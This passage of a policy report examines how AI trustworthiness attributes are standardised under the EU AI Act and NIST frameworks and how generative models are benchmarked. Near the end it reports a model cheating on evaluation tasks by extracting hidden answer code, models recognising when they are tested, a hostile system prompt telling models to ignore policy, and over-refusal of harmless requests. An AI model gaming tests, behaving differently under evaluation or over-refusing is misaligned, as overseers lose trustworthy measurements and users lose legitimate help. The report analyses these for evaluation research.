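| Risk management | 9 | 18228 | In development |
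| Quality and governance of data | 10 | 18284 on data sets, 18283 on bias | In development |
| Logging | 12 | 18229-1, trustworthiness framework | In development |
| Transparency | 13 | 18229-1 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | 18229-1 | In development |
| Accuracy | 15 | 18229-2, trustworthiness framework | In development |
| Robustness | 15 | 18229-2 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | 18282 | In development |
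| Quality management | 17 | 18286 | Published and cited |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | 18285 | In development |

The statuses come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, confirms that 18286 was the first standard the Commission cited for the Act. A provider that follows it is presumed to conform with Article 17, on quality management, but not with Article 15, which covers accuracy. A company could therefore have a legally recognised way to organise its work on accuracy before it had a legally recognised way to show that its product was accurate enough.

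JTC 21 is also preparing a report on how the standards fit together. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, that report will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

### What the drafts demand

Outsiders can't easily check whether 18229-2 sets minimum levels of accuracy or robustness, because standards projects are confidential while under way, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes. (ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, takes part in JTC 21.) The public can comment on a draft only when it reaches the public enquiry stage.

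The Commission's request gives some idea of what the standards will contain. It asked for specifications that secure an appropriate level of accuracy and let providers declare it, and for metrics for particular kinds of system where these are justified. On robustness, it asked the committee to consider errors, faults and the system's interaction with its surroundings. A standard could meet these requests without setting any minimum values.

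The European Commission has a more demanding test for finished standards, which it described in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. Under the checklist its officials will use, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should also concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company.

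These criteria in effect favour performance standards, as NIST's 2019 plan did. The first standard to pass nevertheless covers how a company manages its work, because Article 17 itself requires a management system. The accuracy standard will be a better test of the checklist. If it requires providers to choose a suitable threshold and justify it, an official could reasonably object that this leaves room for arbitrary choice. A provider could reasonably reply that the word "appropriate" in the Act leaves the same room.

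### Missed deadlines and the Omnibus

JTC 21 missed its April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August 2025. In October 2025, the boards that oversee its work adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available in the last quarter of 2026. The package also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

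The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July 2026, then postponed the Act's deadlines for high-risk AI before most of the duties took effect. The duties now apply to the sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the delay allows time to put the necessary standards and support measures in place.

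The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if some standards are still missing. The delay may also leave some systems permanently exempt, because the Act generally covers systems already in service on those dates only if their design later changes significantly. If a private clinic installs an X-ray program in July 2028 and its design never changes significantly, the program might never have to satisfy Article 15.

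### Was the science missing, or was the procedure slow?

The 2019 plan warned that a standard could come before the science it depends on, and this still seems to have been a risk when the Act was written. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, so lawmakers probably did not think satisfactory methods already existed.

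But JTC 21 originally had only 23 months, so it could have missed its deadline even on a subject that scientists fully understood. When the Commission proposed a reform of European standardisation in October 2026, it put the average time to develop a standard at six years and hoped to reduce it to four, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene*. Counting from the request, six years would have led to publication in May 2029, and four years to publication in May 2027.

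The delays also suggest that the lack of metrics is only part of the explanation. JTC 21 has finished its standard on quality management, but its drafts on risk management and conformity assessment were still in development in October 2026, even though they too are mostly about procedure and barely need metrics.

In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards related to each other, and their structure and scope. The last two are problems of organisation, but a requirement may be vague either because nobody knows how to measure the attribute or because the committee's members can't agree on a stricter one.

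JTC 21 also had to write more from scratch than it might have. It normally adopts suitable international standards, but the Commission ruled that 42001 could not serve for Article 17, partly because the two documents define risk differently. ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Under ISO's definition, a supplier could treat a missed pneumonia mainly as a risk of being sued, whereas the Act's definition requires it to consider the patient. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (September 2024) reported that JTC 21 had also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. This may have produced standards that fit the Act better, but it meant more work under the same deadline.

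The delay is weak evidence that the attributes can't be standardised, because slow procedure, an unrealistic deadline and the mismatch with international standards would probably have caused much of it anyway. Publication on time wouldn't have shown that they can be, since a committee can finish an accuracy standard quickly by leaving every threshold to the provider. A better test is whether two laboratories using 18229-2 on the same system would have to reach the same verdict.

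### Who may decide how much bias is acceptable?

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study the law and ethics of technology at Oxford, argued in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024) that setting standards on fairness or transparency requires answering hard questions about values. Standards bodies, they argued, lack the democratic legitimacy to answer them, a problem that better measurement would not solve. The discussions are technical, which tends to exclude non-experts and the public at large.

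Suppose a hiring program shortlists 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 250 of 1,000 female applicants. US agencies that enforce employment law use a rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign of discrimination. The women's rate is 83% of the men's, so the program passes, although it shortlists 50 fewer women. A European committee could write the same threshold into a standard, and any laboratory could check it. But European courts judge discrimination case by case, without a fixed ratio, so the committee would be settling a question that legislators had left open.

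Laux and colleagues considered two options for standards bodies. A body could decide such questions itself, which raises the greatest problem of legitimacy. The other option, which they found to be the usual practice of one major standards body, is to include only what people already agree on. This leaves the unresolved questions to developers and users, and the finished standard may give a false sense of safety.

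They preferred a third approach, "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and people with the legitimacy to decide in a particular setting would use the results. For the hiring program, a standard could require the provider to publish the shortlisting rates and the number of applicants tested. An employer and its works council could then discuss whether to use the program.

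This proposal suits the state of the science, because a committee can specify how to report a gap before anyone agrees on how large a gap is acceptable. It also goes further than the declaration of accuracy in Article 15, which can use whatever metrics the provider considers relevant. The proposal's weakness is that local decision-makers aren't necessarily the people at risk. An employer might accept a gap because the program saves money, and the rejected applicants would have no say.

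*Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), a second paper by the same three scholars, objected to the idea of trustworthiness behind the law. It argued that the EU treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. Under Article 9, for example, the risk that remains after safeguards must be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgment first. The paper reviewed research on trust in public-sector AI and concluded that trust depends on much more than acceptable risk and that the EU was overstating what its law could achieve.

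For example, a city might use a program to select welfare claims for investigation. Experts could find its error rate acceptable, while claimants distrust it because they can't contest its decisions or because the welfare office has treated them badly before. Certifying the program wouldn't address either reason.

The criticism of the word "trustworthy" is convincing, but it applies less to the legal duties. A limit on error rates can protect claimants whether or not they trust the city. The criticism applies again when someone has to set that limit, because claimants and officials may disagree about how many mistaken investigations are acceptable.

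### The case for leaving it to standards

Defenders of the system argue first that it is useful. Amirifar and Collot, in *Bridging legislation and innovation*, call European standards "key" to implementing the Act. Both work for CEN and CENELEC, so they have a stake in the system. But companies do need to know what to build, and a law that named particular metrics would be slow to change.

The Commission defends the process more fully in its reply to the Ombudsman. Drafting is private and based on consensus, but standards have no legal effect until the Commission has reviewed and cited them. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 but don't draft. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that a standard doesn't satisfy the law, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A committee's mistake about acceptable bias could therefore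 be corrected.

These safeguards work better for some mistakes than for others. The Commission checks whether a standard fulfils the law, but it told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere in the technical content of a standard that does. If the law requires only an "appropriate" level and the standard lets the provider choose it, the standard may pass every check even though no public body has considered the level. An objection is also most useful to those who were able to follow the drafting.

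Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, claimed that a few large companies dominated JTC 21's work, and wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents. The Commission answered that it held no official figures on who takes part, but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That share doesn't measure influence, though, and a company that pays three engineers to attend every meeting may have more of it than a dozen volunteers who come when they can.

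An organisation for small businesses leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU also pays outside groups to take part in standardisation, with grants averaging €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC. These grants cover all subjects, not just AI.

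On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies do this work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A reform the Commission had proposed in October would strengthen the duty to include civil society, academics and small firms, and give everyone free access to the standards written under EU law.

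Article 41 also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself when standards are missing or inadequate. In its reply, the Commission said it had no plans to do so for now, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Common specifications would make elected politicians more clearly responsible for a limit on bias, but the limit would be no easier to measure, and the officials writing the specifications would probably have to consult many of the same experts.

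## Testing the attributes on generative models, 2023 to 2026

While European committees worked on their drafts, the systems that people most wanted to test were changing. NIST had written its 2019 list mainly for classifiers. A chest X-ray classifier, for example, gives one of two answers, and a tester can compare each with a radiologist's. Generative models, which produce text, images or sound, don't fit that pattern. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which write by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. A hospital might use the same LLM to summarise records, answer patients' questions and draft letters to insurers.

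### One model, thousands of uses

The AI RMF ties validity to a specific intended use, but the developer of a general-purpose LLM has no single use to validate it against. A hospital that uses the model has particular uses in mind, but it didn't train the model and probably can't see the training data. NIST made validity the base for the other six characteristics, so this problem affects them too.

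Open-ended output is harder to score because two good summaries of the same patient's record may share few sentences, while a bad summary may differ from a good one only in a drug dose. Each summary needs a judge, but human judges are slow and disagree with one another, and a program adds its own errors to the result.

An LLM's behaviour also depends on the prompt, the text it receives. The company that deploys the model usually supplies part of the prompt, as standing instructions called a system prompt, and the user supplies the rest. A laboratory therefore tests a model together with a set of instructions, and the result may not hold for others.

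### NIST's Generative AI Profile

NIST responded in July 2024 with a supplement to the AI RMF, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. The supplement keeps the seven characteristics and adds twelve risks that generative models create or worsen. The risks include easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, leaks of personal data, and "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated false content.

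NIST matched each risk to the trustworthiness characteristics it threatens. It listed safety for ten of the twelve risks. It matched confabulation to validity, safety, fairness and explainability, so one invented drug dose could count against four characteristics. This overlap makes sense as a description of harm, but it doesn't help a committee that wants a separate test for each characteristic.

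Some of the risks concern subjects not on the list of seven characteristics. One is environmental impact, which NIST says there is no agreed way to estimate. Another is emotional entanglement between people and AI systems, which could harm users psychologically.

The Profile goes further than the AI RMF on thresholds. It suggests that organisations set minimum performance thresholds and use them to decide whether to deploy a system. It also suggests that they record which risks they can't measure, and why, and plan how to halt development or deployment if a risk becomes unacceptable. But NIST gives no values for the thresholds, and following the advice is voluntary.

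NIST warned that the tests then available may be inadequate, unsystematic or badly matched to real use, and that passing a professional exam written for humans doesn't show that a model is valid or reliable in that profession. It expected the gap between benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and real use to be especially wide for generative models, because these models are sensitive to prompts and people use them in many settings.

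### Scoring many attributes at once

Researchers had already started to build broader tests. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives: toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics (recognising whether an action is morally wrong), fairness and three kinds of robustness. The robustness tests covered deliberate attacks, unfamiliar inputs and misleading examples in the prompt.

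The toxicity test shows how much the instructions matter. Wang and colleagues gave each model about 1,200 harmless sentence openings and 1,200 that tend to draw out offensive text. The model completed each opening 25 times, and an automated detector scored the results. The table shows the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 completions was toxic:

| Model | System prompt | Provocative openings | Harmless openings |
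|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 (Davinci) | None | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary | 32% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 31% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Hostile | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | Hostile | 100% | 100% |

The hostile prompt told the model to ignore OpenAI's policy and, preferably, to be rude. If the limit for harmless openings were 1%, GPT-4 would pass with the ordinary prompt and fail completely with the hostile one. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 may be easier to misuse because it follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones.

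The result also depends on the number of attempts per opening. If every completion had a 1.5% chance of being toxic, about 31% of openings would produce at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts, but only about 7% would in five. If a standard set a limit without fixing the number of attempts, a tester could lower the result by making fewer.

TrustLLM, a benchmark from 2024, is based on eight principles, which *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) lists as truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. It has tests for only the first six. Transparency and accountability had been hard to test in classifiers too. The benchmark covered more than a dozen models and, according to *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), revealed systematic gaps between developers' stated aims and how the models behaved.

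*From Interpretability to Control* describes such benchmarks as snapshots. Developers replace their models often, so the DecodingTrust scores provide little information about the models a buyer can get in 2026. Newer studies still use the tests themselves.

### Newer benchmarks, narrower uses

Some successors concentrate on one use. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) tests models on eight qualities for use in mental health, including whether they recognise a crisis and refer the person for help, and whether they avoid reinforcing harmful beliefs. No model did well on all eight. General-purpose models did well across many tasks but had serious problems with robustness, ethics and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). Models specialised for mental health held reasonable conversations but struggled with tasks that required more knowledge or involved more risk.

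Writing a standard for a specific use restores part of what validation needs. A committee writing for mental health services can decide that missing a suicidal user is worse than making an unnecessary referral, and set limits on each kind of error accordingly. A general list of attributes would probably not include crisis recognition.

Other benchmarks cover new kinds of model. *TrustLDM* (2026) tests diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right. It uses 500 examples to test privacy but only 200 to test fairness. In the fairness test, the model predicts whether each of 100 men and 100 women earns more than $50,000. If a model is wrong about a quarter of the time, chance alone could produce a gap of about 12 percentage points between the two groups. So 200 examples are enough to find a large bias but too few to enforce a limit of, say, five points.

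There is also the question of how to combine the scores. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), a study of small language models, used TrustLLM's dimensions to measure what happens when developers "prune" a model, removing some of its internal connections to make it cheaper to run. These are the scores for Google's Gemma-1.1-7B and two of the five pruned versions:

| Score | Original | Unstructured SparseGPT | 4:8 Wanda |
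|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ethics | 82.2% | 81.1% | 74.9% |
| Privacy | 60.1% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Robustness | 68.9% | 63.8% | 63.6% |
| Fairness | 44.7% | 38.4% | 54.5% |
| Average of the four | 64.0% | 60.4% | 61.4% |

The Wanda version scores worse than the SparseGPT version on ethics, privacy and robustness, but its average is higher because its fairness score is 16 points higher. A standard that required an average of 61% would accept Wanda and reject SparseGPT, so better fairness would make up for worse privacy, as in the hospital's weighted scores.

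In four of the five pruned versions, all four scores fell, which means that pruning made the model worse. The one improvement, in the Wanda version's fairness score, may reflect how unstable that score is more than a tradeoff between fairness and the other attributes, because fairness swung widely in both directions, ranging from 24% to 55% across the five versions.

### What training on human preferences changed

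Developers usually train LLMs on human preferences to make them more helpful and less harmful. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested whether this also improves trustworthiness. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and in their experiment it had two stages:

1. The model learned to imitate the replies that people had preferred in about 100,000 comparisons, taken from a public data set by the AI company Anthropic.
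2. The model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. One version, called PPO, used a separate program that scored each reply, and another, DPO, learned from the pairs directly.

The researchers used four models with between 1.4 billion and about 7 billion parameters: three from the Pythia family and Llama-7B. They tested each model before training and after each stage. The changes in the last column are relative, averaged over the four models and both versions of the second stage:

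| Attribute | Test | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Share of 983 wrongful actions that the model fails to recognise | Improved by 31% |
| Toxicity | Worst of five completions | No clear change |
| Stereotype bias | Share of 1,152 stereotyped statements the model agrees with | Worsened by 150% |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | Worsened by 25% |
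| Privacy | Share of 1,800 prompts that reveal information the user asked it to protect | Worsened by 12% |

On the ethics test, the models missed 56.8% of wrongful actions before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. Their agreement with stereotypes rose from less than 40% to more than 80%. Most of the increase in bias and loss of truthfulness came from the imitation stage, while the privacy leaks came mainly from the second stage.

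The models are small and old by 2026 standards. Li and colleagues didn't test larger models, but they expected similar results because earlier research had found that size alone didn't make models more trustworthy in these respects. The experiment also deliberately left out training data aimed at bias or privacy, which developers can add.

The results therefore leave open whether a model can be both helpful and unbiased. Li and colleagues blamed the data. For example, the preferred replies were less toxic on average than the rejected ones, but 5.7% of the preferred ones were still highly toxic, so a model that imitated them learned some toxicity too. The researchers estimated how much each training example had contributed to each change and suggested removing the most harmful examples, but had not tested this. If it worked, the conflict would be one that research can reduce, like the losses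 on the CIFAR-10 images.

### Refusals, privacy and fairness

The most familiar complaint about safety training is that it makes models refuse harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on a test made up only of dangerous requests, so *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) measures over-refusal alongside safety, truthfulness and bias. It uses XSTest, a set of harmless prompts designed to trigger unnecessary refusals, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

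Making a given model more cautious usually reduces dangerous answers and increases needless refusals. But a model that is better at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones can reduce both. A standard would need a separate limit for each kind of error.

The scoring rule can also make a tradeoff appear where none exists. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025) notes that most trustworthiness metrics count refusals as errors. Suppose one model answers all of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, while another declines 150 and gets 723 of the other 850 right. The second model scores 72.3% against the first's 80%, although 85% of its answers are right. Whether it is less accurate or more careful depends on whether it should have answered those 150 questions.

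Wang and colleagues' results don't support a simple conflict between privacy and accuracy either. GPT-4, generally the more capable model, protected personal details in a conversation better than GPT-3.5, but it leaked more with some specially written prompts. Small changes in wording also mattered. The models would reveal information they had received "confidentially" but not "in confidence". These tests concern what a model repeats from a conversation, so they don't measure how much differential privacy, which protects training data, reduces accuracy.

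Wang and colleagues reported a tradeoff between accuracy and fairness. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on balanced test data but less fair on unbalanced data. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison is weak evidence that accuracy caused the unfairness. The researchers also found that the models' predictions became fairer when the prompt included 16 examples balanced between groups, which suggests that at least part of the problem is avoidable.

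### Do the tests measure what their names suggest?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. A test can lack construct validity even if it has thousands of questions and gives the same result every time. In the Profile, NIST includes construct validity in what organisations should identify and document.

The ethics result in *More RLHF, More Trust?* may reflect a greater tendency to answer "yes". The researchers asked the models whether each of 983 immoral actions was against human morality, so "yes" was always correct. In the bias test, they asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, and "yes" was always wrong. A model that merely said "yes" more often would therefore have scored better on ethics and worse on bias.

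Li and colleagues thought the training had made the models more inclined to agree with users, and gave this as the likely reason for the rise in bias. The same tendency could explain part of the gain in ethics. Adding an equal number of innocent actions to the test would have helped show whether a model recognizes immoral actions or just tends to say "yes". Without them, a model that condemns every action could pass the test and be certified.

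Truthfulness has a similar difficulty. The 817 questions come from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. A model can learn to avoid these misconceptions and still invent legal cases. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which general-purpose models gave invented or false answers to between 58% and 88% of checkable questions about US case law. A law firm would have learned little about this risk from a TruthfulQA score.

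*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from October 2026, says that neither high overall accuracy nor equal numbers across groups is enough to establish fairness, because the right criterion depends on the task. Predicting incomes from personal records is a convenient test for an LLM, but few people use a chatbot for that. A model that does this evenly for men and women may not give them equally good medical advice.

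*TRUSTVIS* (2025) adds that researchers mostly test attributes in isolation, and that unreliable ways of generating test data make results hard to reproduce or compare. Its framework tests a model's safety while the model is under attack, which seems closer to what a deployed system would face.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the most advanced models, on software tasks. It failed to get a usable measurement because the result depended so heavily on how it scored cheating (METR, 2026). A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Time horizon measures capability and isn't one of NIST's seven characteristics, but a standard for advanced models could easily refer to it.

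GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
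|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the range reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

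Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that threshold if cheating counted as failure, and far above it if cheating counted as success. Even if everyone agreed to use METR's standard method, the range of 5 to 40 hours includes 24, so the test couldn't determine whether the model needed the safeguards.

The right scoring rule also depends on what the threshold is for. A buyer who wants a model that programs reliably should count cheating as failure, because code that passes a test without doing the job is useless. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities has a reason not to, because finding a hidden answer takes skill, and counting it as failure would make a model look less capable the more it cheated. A standard would have to set the rule before the test, and might need a different rule for each purpose.

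METR still assessed the risk, judging that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That seems a reasonable use of incomplete evidence, but it is an expert judgment that another laboratory couldn't repeat like a measurement. METR also warned against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI had the right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

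### When a model recognises the test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reported that signs that a model recognised it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score no longer shows how it will behave in use.

Let *a* be the share of test cases that the model recognises, *f* its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and *g* its rate in the others. The test then measures

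measured rate = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *g*

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves 5% of the time. If it recognises 2% of tests (*a* = 2%), the measured rate of misbehaviour is 4.9%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate is just under 4.0%. If the standard allowed at most 4%, the model would fail early in training and pass later, even though its behaviour outside the test had not changed.

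These rates of misbehaviour are invented, and the error could also go the other way, since a model might misbehave more in a test because it treats the consequences as unreal. Some recognition may also leave no visible sign, so the true share could be higher than 20.6%. A committee could require testers to report how often a model shows signs of recognising the test, but it couldn't correct the score without knowing how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise the test.

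This makes a low measured rate of misbehaviour harder to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring because it was overt and OpenAI had detected and reported similar incidents. METR said that if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, it could become more worried that they had learned to evade detection. Setting a threshold assumes that a lower measured rate is better, which is true only if the test can still detect the misbehaviour.

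### What comparisons can still offer

The tests are still useful for choosing between models or improving one. A buyer can learn something from the fall in the rate of toxic text on harmless openings, from 31% for GPT-3 to 0.3% for GPT-4, without knowing what rate is acceptable. Li and colleagues set no pass mark, but testing before and after each training stage helped them find where the damage arose. NIST suggests in the Profile that organisations consider benchmark results when they select a model to adapt.

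Comparing models requires using the same prompts, number of attempts and scoring rules for each, and the ranking may change with the conditions. On harmless openings, GPT-4 was less toxic than GPT-3.5 with the ordinary prompt but more toxic with the hostile one. GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking also depends on which of METR's figures is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whereas 270 hours would have put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead. Readers can be confident in a ranking when it stays the same under every reasonable way of scoring the test.

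A fairly small test can show a buyer which of two models is better for one particular use. Suppose a hospital has two LLMs summarise the same 500 patient records, and doctors who don't know which model wrote which summary check them for serious errors. On 40 records only model A makes a serious error, and on 20 only model B does. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur only about 1% of the time. The hospital has good reason to prefer B for this task, but it would still have to decide whether B makes few enough errors to use.

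## NIST's change of direction, 2025 and 2026

On 23 July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan with more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies. More than 25 of them name NIST, according to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee the following March. Many continue work NIST proposed in 2019, such as developing the science of measuring AI models and publishing guidelines for evaluating them. But one calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the AI RMF.

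### What could happen to "fair"

In August 2026, thirteen months later, NIST still displayed a notice above the text of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) that a revised version was in progress. The text still included fairness among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST had apparently released no public draft of the revision by December. In April it published a concept note for a supplement on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure", which NIST says will help operators choose risk management practices.

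The instruction does not mention fairness or bias, so it is unclear what will happen to the characteristic "fair with harmful bias managed". The instruction clearly covers the framework's advice to prioritize workforce diversity, equity and inclusion in managing AI risks. It may also cover the definition of fairness, which refers to "equality and equity". An editor could delete "and equity" without changing the rest of the characteristic.

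Removing fairness entirely would be harder to justify, because the law behind the AI RMF requires common definitions for fairness and bias. NIST could still define both terms more narrowly.

A narrower definition might change little for some programs. If an X-ray program misses 10% of pneumonia cases in one group of patients and 20% in another, a hospital can object, without using the word "fair", that the program isn't valid for the second group. But if managers' past decisions were biased, a hiring program could predict them accurately and still shortlist far fewer women, so measuring its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

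### Objectivity as a condition of sale

On the day the Action Plan came out, President Trump also signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy:

- truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory;
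- ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Objectivity, the only attribute that NIST had dropped from its 2019 definition, returned as a condition of federal contracts. In 2019 it may have meant the absence of unfair bias between groups, but in the order it mainly means truth and freedom from ideology. The order is directed against some of the measures developers had taken to reduce bias between groups.

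The administration argues that taxpayers shouldn't pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to a social agenda. The order gives the example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the Action Plan likewise says that systems sold to the government should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". The order applies only to federal purchases and says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

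Critics reply that a rule isn't neutral if it singles out one set of ideas as dogma. Some, including Senator Edward Markey, saw the rule as an attempt to use federal contracts to control speech. A company that adjusts its model to win a contract may also sell that version to its other customers. Jillian Fisher, Ruth Appel and colleagues had argued in a 2025 position paper that complete political neutrality in AI is impossible, but that developers can approximate it.

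The administration has a strong case about the image generator, because a picture of a tenth-century Viking can be historically wrong whatever one thinks of DEI, and a tester could count such errors. Neutrality is harder to measure. One method is to give a model pairs of prompts that ask for help with opposite sides of a question and compare the replies. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs and one of its own models as the grader.

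Suppose a tester writes 100 pairs. Sixty concern values, such as whether to raise a tax, and 40 concern facts on which the evidence clearly favours one side. Model X helps both sides equally every time, so it scores 100% for even-handedness, but it argues for a falsehood in 40 pairs. Model Y treats the sides equally on values but corrects the false claims, so it scores 60%. Leaving out the factual pairs would remove this conflict between neutrality and truth, but partisans often disagree about which questions are factual.

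OMB issued guidance on the order in December 2025. It asks agencies to obtain documents from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, along with a way for users to report answers that violate the order's principles. This approach is close to the disclosure that Laux and colleagues proposed for European standards. The guidance sets no score that a model must reach, so two officials could read the same documents and disagree about whether the model is neutral.

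NIST has tested AI models for one kind of political slant. The Action Plan recommended evaluating Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and NIST reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek advance the party's narratives. Evaluators could run this test because they had a particular set of claims to look for. The test doesn't measure objectivity in general. There was no metric for that in 2019, and there is still none that federal buyers must use.

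### Questions that developers can't see

In July 2026, NIST returned to testing with data it keeps from developers, as it had long done for face recognition. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes NIST's AI Technology Evaluation as a source of exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* likewise describes a testbed NIST launched that month as using such "sequestered" data.

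Secrecy matters because public test questions may end up in a model's training data. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model can solve 60% of such problems when they are new to it. If 300 of the questions were in its training data and it memorized all the answers, it gets those 300 right and 420 of the other 700, and scores 72%. A better model that solves 68% and was trained on none of the questions would rank below it. On hidden questions, the better model should score higher.

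Outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes or judge whether they represent the intended use, and a developer may learn something about them from repeated scores. Still, the programme serves the 2019 task of developing metrics and data sets more directly than NIST's reports of 2020 to 2022 did. It measures performance, so it falls mostly under "valid and reliable", which was already the easiest characteristic to test.

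ARIA, short for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, is a broader attempt. NIST launched it in May 2024 to study what happens when people use a system, as well as how the model scores. Its pilot combined three kinds of test:

1. Scripted tests checked what the application could do.
2. Red teams, groups who play the attacker, tried to make it break its rules.
3. People used it in conditions meant to resemble ordinary life.

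In one of the pilot's scenarios, an application had to discuss television programmes without giving away their plots. It might answer every scripted question correctly and still reveal an ending when a user chats about a favourite character. The third kind of test could catch that failure, but it would cost more and its result would depend on who took part.

ARIA serves two of the 2019 tasks, metrics and research for risk management standards. NIST says ARIA is meant to help organisations evaluate their systems and decide about deployment, so, like the AI RMF, it lets them determine how much risk is acceptable.

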